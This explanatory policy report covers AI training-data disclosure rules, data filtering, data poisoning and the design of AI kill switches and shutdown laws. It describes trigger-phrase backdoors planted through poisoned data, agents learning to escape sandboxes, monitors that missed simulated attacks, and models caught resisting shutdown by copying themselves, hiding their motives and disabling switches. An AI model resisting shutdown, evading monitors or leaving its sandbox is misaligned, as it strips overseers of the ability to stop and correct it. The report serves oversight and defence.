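Training data is harder to trace for outsiders who have only the finished model. An author can plant a canary, a unique string of text, in her work and later test whether the model has learned it. But Shen and colleagues point out that a model can memorise a text without repeating it, and can reproduce a passage that was never in its training data by stitching together fragments. Such a test might catch a developer that left a particular book off its list of training data, but it cannot confirm that the list is complete, because outsiders don't know which other books to test for.

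### What the public and the regulators see

| Rule | What the public sees | What a regulator can see | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A summary of training content on a compulsory template | Technical documentation, on request | Applies to new models since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026; older models have until August 2027 |
| California's AB 2013 | A high-level summary on the developer's website | No special access | In force since January 2026; xAI is challenging it in court |
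| China's rules on generative AI | Little beyond the names of registered services | The source, scale and type of the data, and the labelling rules | In force since August 2023 |

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training. The template requires developers to report the total amount of each kind of data as one of three broad ranges, name large public datasets, describe the websites they crawled, and list the AI models that produced any synthetic data. To protect trade secrets, it requires little information about licensed data and none about the exact mixture of data. The notice adds that the AI Office, which enforces these rules, will not check whether a developer used a particular work.

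OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how little a completed template can reveal. OpenAI trained the model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, but it names only one dataset, Common Crawl, and doesn't specify the version. It says its crawled data starts in about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed, and doesn't explain where the earliest material came from.

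The template asks for the most relevant domain names, but OpenAI gives categories, such as "legal and government resources". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers should list the top 10% of the domains they scraped. The explanatory notice is less clear, because it asks for a summary "in a summarised narrative form" but its footnote gives "example.com" as the kind of name it means. OpenAI can cite the first phrase to defend its answer, but the footnote weakens that defence. In August, AI Accountability Lab found no developer that named the sites it had crawled.

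The Commission recommends that developers tell rights-holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular site. This is fairly close to a membership query, but compliance is voluntary.

The number of published training-data summaries has risen quickly. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found only five documents resembling a summary, and none came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored the Swiss model Apertus at 93% for transparency and Microsoft's Phi-4 at 33%. By 7 August, just after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, had found 39 summaries. The lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80, and 46 models that seem to need a summary but don't have one.

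Quality has improved much less. GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gets a C and a D+. The best grades go mostly to small developers of open models, such as the French company Pleias. The researchers mark developers down for skipping optional fields, so a C does not mean a company has broken the law. But rights-holders can do very little with most of these summaries.

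The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that about 10 companies received questions about safety and about 20 about copyright and training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says more than 30 companies received the copyright and training-data questions, but Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that this was the Commission's total for both subjects.

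The Commission is also considering stronger measures. Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) lists options including record-keeping duties, independent audits, and a presumption that a developer used a work unless it can show otherwise. This presumption would give developers a strong reason to keep good records, since it would be hard to rebut without them.

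California requires less detail. Its legislators weakened the original requirement for "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary", and companies have kept their disclosures high-level. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and general. Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's the most detailed, while Google posted one brief statement covering services from advertising to YouTube. Companies have good reason to be vague, because full disclosure could help copyright holders sue them.

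xAI argues that the law destroys trade secrets and compels speech. In March a federal judge refused to block enforcement while the case continues, which, as the law firm Jones Walker notes, did not settle whether the law is constitutional. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and seemed sceptical of xAI, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

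China relies more on the regulator. Its interim measures on generative AI require companies that serve the public to use lawfully sourced data and to get consent for personal information. During an inspection, a company must explain the source, scale and type of its data and how it labelled the data. Under technical guidance from 2024, companies should reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. They should also check at least 4,000 random items by hand, and at least 96% of those should be acceptable. A national standard with similar aims took effect in November 2025.

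These are numbers that an inspector can check, which neither the EU nor California offers. But much of the targeted content is political. A billion documents with a 96% pass rate could also include 40 million unacceptable ones. Outsiders can't judge how well companies comply, because the regulator doesn't publish the companies' data records.

### Filtering out dangerous material

None of these rules was designed for catastrophic risk. Developers use the EU template to report how they removed *illegal* content, but publishing a description of how to grow a virus is generally legal. OpenAI says it filtered GPT-6 Astra's data for "quality and safety" but gives no details of what it removed.

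Filtering training data can make models safer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, removing text that could help with biological weapons from the training data of some of them. They then tried to teach the filtered models this knowledge by training them further on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Filtering is especially useful for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can strip out safeguards added after training.

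Anthropic's 2025 filtering experiment had a smaller effect, removing about a third of a model's advantage over random guessing on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both experiments used models much smaller than today's frontier systems, which may be able to infer some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

A traceable record would let an inspector confirm that a developer ran the filter it described, on all the data, before training. The inspector could also run a second classifier over the whole collection. Reading a sample would not be enough, because a collection of a billion documents could include about a million dangerous ones even if a random 3,000 contained none. The record of what the filter removed should go only to the inspector, because publishing it would show anyone planning an attack which documents to look for.

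### Finding poisoned data

An attacker can also plant documents that teach a model to misbehave when it sees a secret trigger phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and a more harmful behaviour might be harder to plant.

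An inspector who read 3,000 random documents out of a billion would have less than a one in a thousand chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned documents. Traceability is more useful once someone has discovered the trigger. The developer can then search the training data for it, find out which site the poisoned documents came from, check everything else from that site, and identify each model trained on those documents.

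Fingerprints can prevent another form of this attack. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and whoever buys an expired address can change the picture behind it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) calculates that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a 400-million-image dataset, or about 40,000 images, for $60. If the dataset includes a fingerprint of each original picture, a developer can detect the swap when downloading the file. But a fingerprint cannot help if the picture was already poisoned when the fingerprint was made.

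### Abilities that no document explains

Tracing training data requires more records when other models generated some of it. OpenAI made some of GPT-6 Astra's synthetic data with GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, and some with internal and third-party models that it doesn't name. To trace that data fully, an inspector would need the records for all those models and for any models that helped train them.

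Even a complete record of the synthetic text used to train a model might not explain the text's effects on that model. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the lists never mentioned animals. The effect disappeared when the two models were built from different starting models. An inspector reading the lists would have found nothing wrong, so the identity of the model that generated the data can matter as much as the content.

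In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. If the software rewards an agent for finishing a task and doesn't penalise it for leaving its sandbox, the agent may learn to leave even if no training document describes doing so. For incidents like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, the most useful records would probably be the tasks, the scoring software and a sample of the attempts. The EU template has no field for any of these.

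A model can also look up information that its developer filtered out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. In such cases, a log of the agent's actions would be more useful than any record of its training.

### Removing what a model has learned

If the developer finds out after training that the virologist's post should not have been in the data, it could try machine unlearning on the finished model.

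Current unlearning methods don't reliably remove information from a model. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied unlearning to a set of facts, then retrained the models on some of those facts and tested them on the others. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the facts left out of retraining, which shows that unlearning had left most of the knowledge in place and only made it harder to access. This may be enough to stop casual users of a developer-hosted model, but it is poor protection for an open-weight model, which users can retrain.

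The dependable method is to retrain the model without the post. A developer that logged the order of its training data could restart from the last copy of the model saved before the post was used, instead of from the beginning. The later the post was used in training, the more money this would save. The developer would also have to find every copy and rewritten version of the post, or the new model would learn the same thing again.

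## Kill-switch protocols

Retraining a model can take months, and agents running on the faulty version can do a lot of damage in that time. Switching them off is faster, but Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that no single switch exists, because a powerful AI system runs on many computers. This contradicts President Trump's suggestion that people will always have "a little gear" for stopping a misbehaving robot. A kill switch is a procedure with several steps, and any of them can fail.

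### The parts of a shutdown

Imagine that on a Friday evening, the agent that pays the bank's suppliers starts sending money to a fraudster. To stop it and get back to normal, the bank needs six things:

1. Detection: a person or a monitor notices the payments.
2. Grounds for acting: a written rule settles what justifies a stop, such as more than five payments to a new account in an hour.
3. Authority to decide: a named person, with a deputy for Friday evenings, can order the stop without asking anyone else.
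4. Technical action: someone revokes the agent's access to the payment system.
5. Confirmation: staff check the payment system's own records to make sure that the payments have stopped.
6. Restoration: someone decides when the agent can restart, and with what limits.

The bank can easily forget to confirm that the shutdown stopped every payment. The agent may have left payments in a queue, or passed some invoices to a second agent that is still running. The bank can also restore the agent too soon. If hidden text in an email caused the payments and the email is still in the inbox, the agent will read it again on Monday.

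Detection is probably the weakest part currently. Anthropic tested its monitoring of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. According to Axios, the monitoring caught eight attacks every time, 12 only sometimes, and 20 never. Running the same monitor repeatedly would help with the 12, but the 20 would need a different detection method. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, only some of which have since been fixed.

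### Where a shutdown can act

A shutdown can stop a single task or an entire building full of computers. The table uses the invoice agent as an example.

| Level | What stops | What could carry on | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | The batch of invoices the agent is working on | The agent's other sessions | The bank |
| Credentials | Everything the agent does through those accounts | Actions through any account the bank doesn't know it can use | The bank, or whoever runs the payment system |
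| The model's public service | Every customer's use of the model through its developer | Copies that other companies host | The developer |
| A data centre | Everything running in the building | The same model in other data centres | The data centre's operator |
| Chips | All computation on the chips covered | Chips without the mechanism | Whoever controls the chips' authorisation |

For most agents, revoking credentials is the best place to start. An agent without credentials can still make plans, but it can't pay anyone, and a bank can revoke its payment credentials without the developer's help. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that works partly this way. An operator can halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the halt holds even if the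 agent tries to evade it. That is plausible for the credentials the product manages, but if the agent has found an employee's password, somebody still has to change it.

Shutdowns at higher levels stop more harmful activity but also more harmless activity. Switching off a model's public service to stop one bank's agent would cut off every other customer. Closing a data centre could take offline websites and medical records that have nothing to do with AI.

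The most ambitious proposal, made in 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, is an AI chip that would run only with a valid "operating license". If licences expired every month, the controller could stop a runaway system without access to it, by letting its chips' licences expire. A failure in the licensing service would also stop lawful work. The think tank accepts that existing versions of the technology need hardening against attack, and that countries would have to coordinate to get the mechanism into all the most advanced chips. Chips already in use would presumably remain outside the system for years.

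### Nine thousand actions in fifteen minutes

Suppose an agent performs 10 actions a second, and the people in charge take 5 minutes to detect a problem, 9 minutes to decide what to do and 1 minute to act. The agent can perform 9,000 actions in those 15 minutes, including 5,400 while people are deciding.

| Arrangement | Detect | Decide | Act | Actions before the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 5 minutes | 9 minutes | 1 minute | 9,000 |
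| Software detects, people decide and act | 5 seconds | 9 minutes | 1 minute | 6,050 |
| People detect, and a duty officer can act alone | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 1 minute | 4,200 |
| Software does everything | 5 seconds | None | 1 second | 60 |

Better monitoring alone prevents about a third of the agent's actions. Giving one person the authority to stop the agent prevents more than half and costs almost nothing. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts also limits decision time, but an agent taking ten actions per second could still take 18,000 in that time. OpenAI eventually aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

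Many agents are much slower. One that acts every ten seconds would take only 90 actions in the same 15 minutes, and a person could probably stop it in time to prevent most of the damage. But a single action can cause serious damage if it deletes a database or sends a confidential file.

A circuit breaker can stop a system automatically when a measurement crosses a set limit, which helps when people would react too slowly. India's guidelines suggest circuit breakers for high-velocity trading, and stock exchanges already use them. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 during the day normally pauses trading for 15 minutes, without anyone first deciding whether the fall is justified. A breaker for the invoice agent could suspend its credentials if it pays more than $20,000 in ten minutes or sends money to three new accounts in an hour.

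A circuit breaker can only react to what it measures. A fraudster who knew the limit could steal $19,000 at a time, so the bank would still need its daily cap and morning check. Breakers also trip by mistake. If a bank ran 1,000 agents and each one's breaker tripped falsely once every 1,000 hours, the bank would have about one false alarm an hour. This would be tolerable if each false alarm paused a single agent for a few minutes, but not if it shut down the whole payment system. Automatic stops therefore work best at the narrowest level that contains the harm, with people deciding on any wider shutdown.

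### What the American bills would do

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face incident. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that AI companies, not the government, would have to build the switch and carry out any order to use it.

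The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the sponsors' draft of 13 July, would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing at market prices. It would impose duties on any company that offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue threshold could exclude a new developer until the year after it first earns that much, but the Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year.

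A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from answering, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The department would also consider requiring gentler measures to use first, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version. The secretary could order a company to act only after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and after determining that one of these incidents had occurred:

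- The system interfered with a lawful instruction to shut down.
- It caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage by doing something its developer or operator didn't intend.
- It hid an ability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

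Only one of these requires damage, so the government could act early. But the others could also cover trivial events. For example, an agent that leaves an embarrassing step out of its log has arguably hidden an action from a monitor. The main protection against overreaction is that the order must be proportionate to the incident.

The draft also excludes anything that happens during red-teaming "or other structured testing". This makes sense for a simulated escape, but the Hugging Face incident began as a test. OpenAI could have argued that the law didn't apply, and the government could have replied that a test stops being structured once the agents are inside another company's systems. It would be better to exclude only events that stay inside the test environment, so that nobody has to settle that argument in an emergency.

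A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn affected users where it could, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check, by visiting if necessary, which is better than relying on the company's word. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. Asking the department to reconsider would not suspend the order, and the request would count as refused if the department hadn't replied after five days. Breaking the rules on emergency orders could cost up to $20 million a day. At the maximum rate, a company that had just met the $500 million revenue threshold would lose that amount in 25 days.

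The draft sets no expiry date for an order and no test for restarting a system, so a company might have to sue to get its service back. It could also delay detection, because companies would have 15 days to report an incident. An agent taking 10 actions a second could take almost 13 million in that time. The department could act sooner if it found out some other way, but an emergency power needs a reporting deadline of hours.

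PolicyRisk's bill tracker lists the AI Kill Switch Act as in committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The Frontier Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July, would allow the government to act before an incident. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This power would be more useful against a model that hadn't escaped yet, but officials would have to predict a catastrophe, which is much harder than recognising that a system has ignored a shutdown order.

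The Stop Rogue AI Act is mostly about finding and tracking AI agents, because an organisation can't shut down an agent it doesn't know about. The bill's sponsors are Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) says that most organisations can't reliably tell how many unauthorised agents are in their systems or what those agents can reach. The bill would direct NIST to write standards for listing every agent, verifying who built it, monitoring it in real time and revoking its access at any moment. Federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and use agents, but the standards would be voluntary for other companies.

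These standards would help a bank with detection and credentials, where a small improvement is likely to do the most good. The bill's supporters include Infoblox and GoDaddy, which want the standards to use existing internet infrastructure such as the domain name system. Both companies make money from that system, but it is still a reasonable basis for the standards. The sponsors say they introduced the bill on 9 September, but a week later WLRN still listed it as not formally introduced.

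### Amendments to the UK's cyber security bill

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a shutdown power as New Clause 12 of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The campaign group ControlAI says in its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked on the clause with him. UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) lists eleven other backers, including Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs. The Commons debated the bill on 16 June, and Hansard's record, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), gives the clause in full.

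The clause would let ministers make regulations giving the Secretary of State power to shut down a data centre or the AI systems in it. Until ministers made those regulations, nobody would have the power. It differs from the American draft in several ways:

| Question | US AI Kill Switch Act | UK New Clause 12 |
|---|---|---|
| What are the grounds? | A listed incident has occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI has helped to compromise an important network, and that this poses a catastrophic risk |
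| Who has to carry out the order? | The AI company | The data centre's operator, or officials if it breaks the rules |
| What does the legislature get? | A report, with no deadline | A report within seven days, and a debate if possible |
| Does anyone rehearse? | The draft doesn't require it | Data centres must hold regular emergency exercises |
| What has to happen before a restart? | Nothing specified | An incident report and measures to prevent a repeat |

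The British clause is better on rehearsal and restoration. It also requires secure channels for sending the order, which would matter if a cyberattack had disabled ordinary email. But it would allow a shutdown only after a network had been compromised, so a model's refusal to obey a shutdown order would not be sufficient grounds. The clause guarantees a right to go to the High Court only against officials who intervene to enforce the rules. A data centre operator that obeyed a mistaken order would have no explicit right under the clause to challenge it or claim compensation.

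In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers, which he called a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* quotes Mark Boost, head of the British cloud company Civo, who supports the powers but thinks Britain's dependence on foreign technology is the bigger problem. Civo would benefit if the government bought more British technology. ITPro also reported that the new AI minister would consider regulating AI only if it put public safety at risk.

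Under the government's own amendments in the House of Lords' *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), a minister could instead order an organisation, such as a power company, to stop using a supplier's product or to disable it. The minister would have to consider the order necessary and proportionate to a risk to national security. These powers would cover technology in general, wherever the supplier is.

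That gives them a longer reach than Sobel's clause in one respect. If a British power company used a model hosted in Virginia, closing every data centre in London would not stop the model, but an order to the power company would disconnect it. The government's route is a poor substitute in a fast emergency, though, because the minister would have to consult both the customer and the supplier first, unless this would harm national security, and would have to give the customer a reasonable time to comply. An order would also have no effect on a runaway system that no regulated organisation was using.

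### The American restrictions of June 2026

The US government has already cut off access to powerful AI models without any of these bills. In June 2026, it restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 without waiting for either to cause an incident. Arab48's *مشروع قانون أميركي يقترح "زر قتل" للذكاء الاصطناعي في حالات الطوارئ* (2026) reports Lieu's explanation that the Commerce Department temporarily limited the models' availability because of their cybersecurity abilities.

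The US government used existing executive powers to restrict Fable 5. The Commerce Department administers export controls, which often treat foreigners differently from Americans, and this restriction did the same. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, described it on 16 June as a decision to withdraw access from foreign nationals.

This was therefore different from shutting down a rogue system. A model trying to escape its developer's control is just as dangerous when all its users are American. A nationality rule can at best keep the model away from foreign attackers, and only if the company can tell who is foreign. A British bank using Fable 5 could have lost access to its agent overnight because of its staff's nationality, even if the agent had caused no harm and broken no rules.

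The government lifted the restrictions soon afterwards. The episode shows that a government can act quickly against a hosted model, because a few companies control access to it. Restoring access is also relatively simple when the model and its infrastructure are intact. But the episode was a much easier test than a real emergency, since Anthropic controlled both models and neither was resisting.

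The AI Kill Switch Act would not have authorised these restrictions, because a dangerous ability is not one of its listed incidents. It would not have prevented them either, because it does not limit the government's other powers. If Congress wants to limit when officials can cut off a model, it will have to change those powers too.

The main lesson for other countries was that someone else can already shut off the AI they use. Onwurah used the case to ask how the UK would stop foreign decisions from disrupting its public services. ITPro cites a survey by Proton, a Swiss privacy company, in which 74% of respondents worried about losing access to their services. India has the same problem, since it mostly uses foreign models. Its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, has called for a way to stop AI systems. An Indian order could not switch off a server in California, so it would have to work mostly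 by cutting off the credentials and connections of Indian banks, hospitals and other users. Those users would also need a fallback in case Washington cut them off first.

### Copies, backups and dependent users

No order can recall stolen weights or the downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The American draft would require the Department of Homeland Security to consider how developers release their weights when it updates its definitions. That might extend the law to more companies, but it would not recover any copies.

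A switch at another level can still help. If the bank runs its invoice agent on an open-weight model, it can revoke the agent's credentials as easily as it could with any other model. A cloud company can close the account of a customer who uses a copy for cyberattacks. But nobody can find and stop every copy, so a developer has to judge correctly whether a model is too dangerous before releasing its weights.

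An order to close a single data centre is also unlikely to stop a large hosted service completely, because companies run the same model in many data centres and send users to another when one fails. The developer can stop its own service everywhere from its central systems, which is a good reason to give the order to the developer first. Powers to close data centres are more useful as a backup if the developer refuses or has lost control.

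Shutting down a widely used model would hurt people who had done nothing wrong. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) describes the bill as a concern for businesses that need continuity. A bank that used the model to pay suppliers could have its clerks do this by hand for a few days. A hospital that used the model to decide which scans doctors read first would have a more urgent problem, especially if it had reassigned the staff who used to decide.

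The American draft directs officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require a way to move users to a backup or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version will probably be the quickest replacement, but it may share the fault that caused the emergency. A different developer's model is less likely to share that fault, but a hospital would need to have tested it beforehand. Regulators should ask essential services for proof that they can work without their main model for a week. Without that proof, officials may hesitate to use the kill switch, leaving the agent running for longer.

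### Who else could use the switch

A government could use a shutdown power to punish a company that had criticised it, or to favour a competitor. The June restrictions show how much officials can do on their own judgment, though they are not evidence of such abuse. The safeguards in the bills are useful, but most apply after an order has been issued. A small company might lose its customers before an appeals court ruled. It would be better for an order to expire after a week unless a judge renewed it, which would still let officials act immediately in an emergency.

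Criminals and hostile states could also try to take over the switch. During the Commons debate, one MP said that Norway and Denmark had discovered kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China, and that these switches could have disabled their public transport. Remote control of every customer's AI agents would be just as attractive to them. Requiring two people to approve the widest shutdowns would make a takeover harder but would slow the response. One person's approval should be enough to stop a single agent's session, because a wrongful stop there does little harm.

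### Systems that avoid being switched off

An AI system might also try to prevent its own shutdown, even without any fear of death, because being switched off would keep it from achieving its goal. An agent with invoices to process by Friday, for example, would miss the deadline if someone switched it off on Thursday. Models have already been caught trying the three methods of resistance that Semafor lists: copying themselves across the internet, hiding their motives and disabling the switch.

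These cases are good evidence that current models can resist shutdown. They are weaker evidence of how often models would do so in ordinary use, because experimenters often put models in artificial situations where shutdown conflicts with the task. A bank's agent may never face such a conflict, but a developer with millions of users should expect even rare behaviour to occur somewhere. A more capable model would presumably be better at resisting shutdown.

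The agent should have no control over its own kill switch. It should not be able to log in to the system that revokes its credentials, edit its monitor's settings or create new accounts for itself. The bank can first instruct the agent to stop, but it should also be able to cut off access without the agent's cooperation. The American draft is right to treat interference with a shutdown as grounds for action even if the interference does no damage, because an uncooperative system may be much harder to stop by the time it causes damage.

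Kill-switch protocols would not reliably stop a system that had already copied itself to computers nobody knew about. Axios describes kill switches as a possible last line of defence, and notes that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Having a kill switch is therefore a poor reason to release a model that might escape.

### Narrow switches and regular drills

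Most emergencies will probably be less dramatic than an escape. An agent will pay the wrong people, delete the wrong files or attack the wrong computer, and someone will need to revoke its access quickly. A narrow shutdown works well for this, even if it would fail against a superhuman AI. People will also use it more readily, because stopping one agent by mistake does little harm.

If a few drills cut the decision time in the timing example from nine minutes to two, the agent would take 4,200 fewer actions. A drill might also reveal that the only person with the right password is on holiday, or that revoking the agent's credentials leaves 50 payments in the queue. The bank should also practise restoration, by reconciling its accounts and restarting the agent with a lower payment limit. But drills can't do much about an agent that nobody notices, as the three-day delay in the UK AI Security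 Institute's July tests showed.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has complained that the AI industry has an accelerator but no brake. He has also asked whether a third party should be able to verify that a kill switch works. Third parties should have that ability, at least for the largest developers, because a company has little reason to disclose that its switch is slow or broken. The American draft requires officials to verify a shutdown after an order, when it may be too late to fix a fault.

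An outside tester could arrive unannounced, choose a model running in a test environment and ask the company to stop it. The tester would time each step and watch the network traffic directly instead of relying on the company's dashboard. The tester could then repeat the exercise with the usual decision-maker unavailable. These tests would show whether and how quickly the company could stop the systems it knew about. They could not rule out a hidden copy elsewhere, so the tester would also need to check how well the company guards its model weights.

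## Who enforces the binding duties and what a breach costs

An outside tester who finds a broken kill switch can tell the company and perhaps the public, but someone with legal power has to make the company fix it. The table compares six ways to organise that power, and a country can use more than one.

| Design | Who checks | What they can do | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central regulator (the EU's AI Office) | One public body with technical staff | Demand documents, test models, fine developers, order a model off the market | A small staff has to watch many models |
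| Sector regulators (India) | Whoever already supervises banks, telecom operators and so on | Inspect, fine or suspend the local firm | They have little hold on the developer |
| Approval before release | An agency that examines each model first | Delay or refuse a release | It is slow and gives officials a lot of power |
| Licensed private verifiers | Private firms with a state licence | Refuse to certify a developer | Developers can shop for a lenient verifier |
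| Industry body | An organisation that the companies fund and join | Write rules, inspect, fine or expel members | Members may go easy on one another |
| Liability in court | A judge, after a victim sues | Award damages or order a company to stop | The harm has already happened, and the victim has to prove its cause |

### The EU's AI Office

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office now has three main powers, which Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes as steps of increasing severity:

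1. It can demand documents from the developer, including its technical documentation and safety reports.
2. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code.
3. It can require the developer to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A developer can also offer voluntary commitments during talks with the office. The Commission can then make them legally binding and close the matter.

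The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. The same cap applies to a developer that ignores a request for documents, gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model. The official text does not contain the lower 1% cap that Christoph gives for these failures. The developer can answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

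Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could earn an extra €300 million by skipping some required tests and releasing a model early. The largest possible fine is €600 million. If the developer sees a one in five chance of paying that, its expected cost is €120 million, so breaking the rules looks profitable. Losing access to the EU market for a year would cost it far more, €4 billion in turnover, if a fifth of its sales are there. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

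The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls them its "first tool of choice", with the formal powers in reserve. The first formal requests for information followed in late August. According to Mondaq, those about safety covered outside evaluations, model security and how developers monitor models after release.

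In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

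These cases could depend on whether the Act covers a model still in testing. Some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during tests but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The Commission may need a court to accept this interpretation, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources mention a safer argument, that the companies failed to properly assess the risks of their own research.

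Staffing is an obvious weakness. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain and other groups have since complained, in a letter that Uuk summarises, that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Giving the EU that ability seems more urgent than raising the fines, since the Commission can't punish a false statement it has no way to detect.

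Penalties are unlikely to come quickly. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, the Commission opened its first case within months but fined nobody in the first year. In July 2026, almost three years after the law's duties for these platforms began, it fined the marketplace AliExpress €550 million, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026).

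### High-risk systems and national authorities

The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as the bank's loan agent, were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which lawmakers adopted on 8 July, postponed them. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

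National authorities will enforce most of these rules. The AI Office supervises a system only if the same company built both the system and the underlying model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. A bank that builds its loan agent on another company's model would answer to a national authority, while the model's developer would answer to the AI Office. If the agent refused loans unfairly, the two authorities would have to work out whether the fault lay in the model or in how the bank used it.

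By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point, although the deadline was August 2025 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The postponement gives the others time to catch up, but rejected loan applicants will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection.

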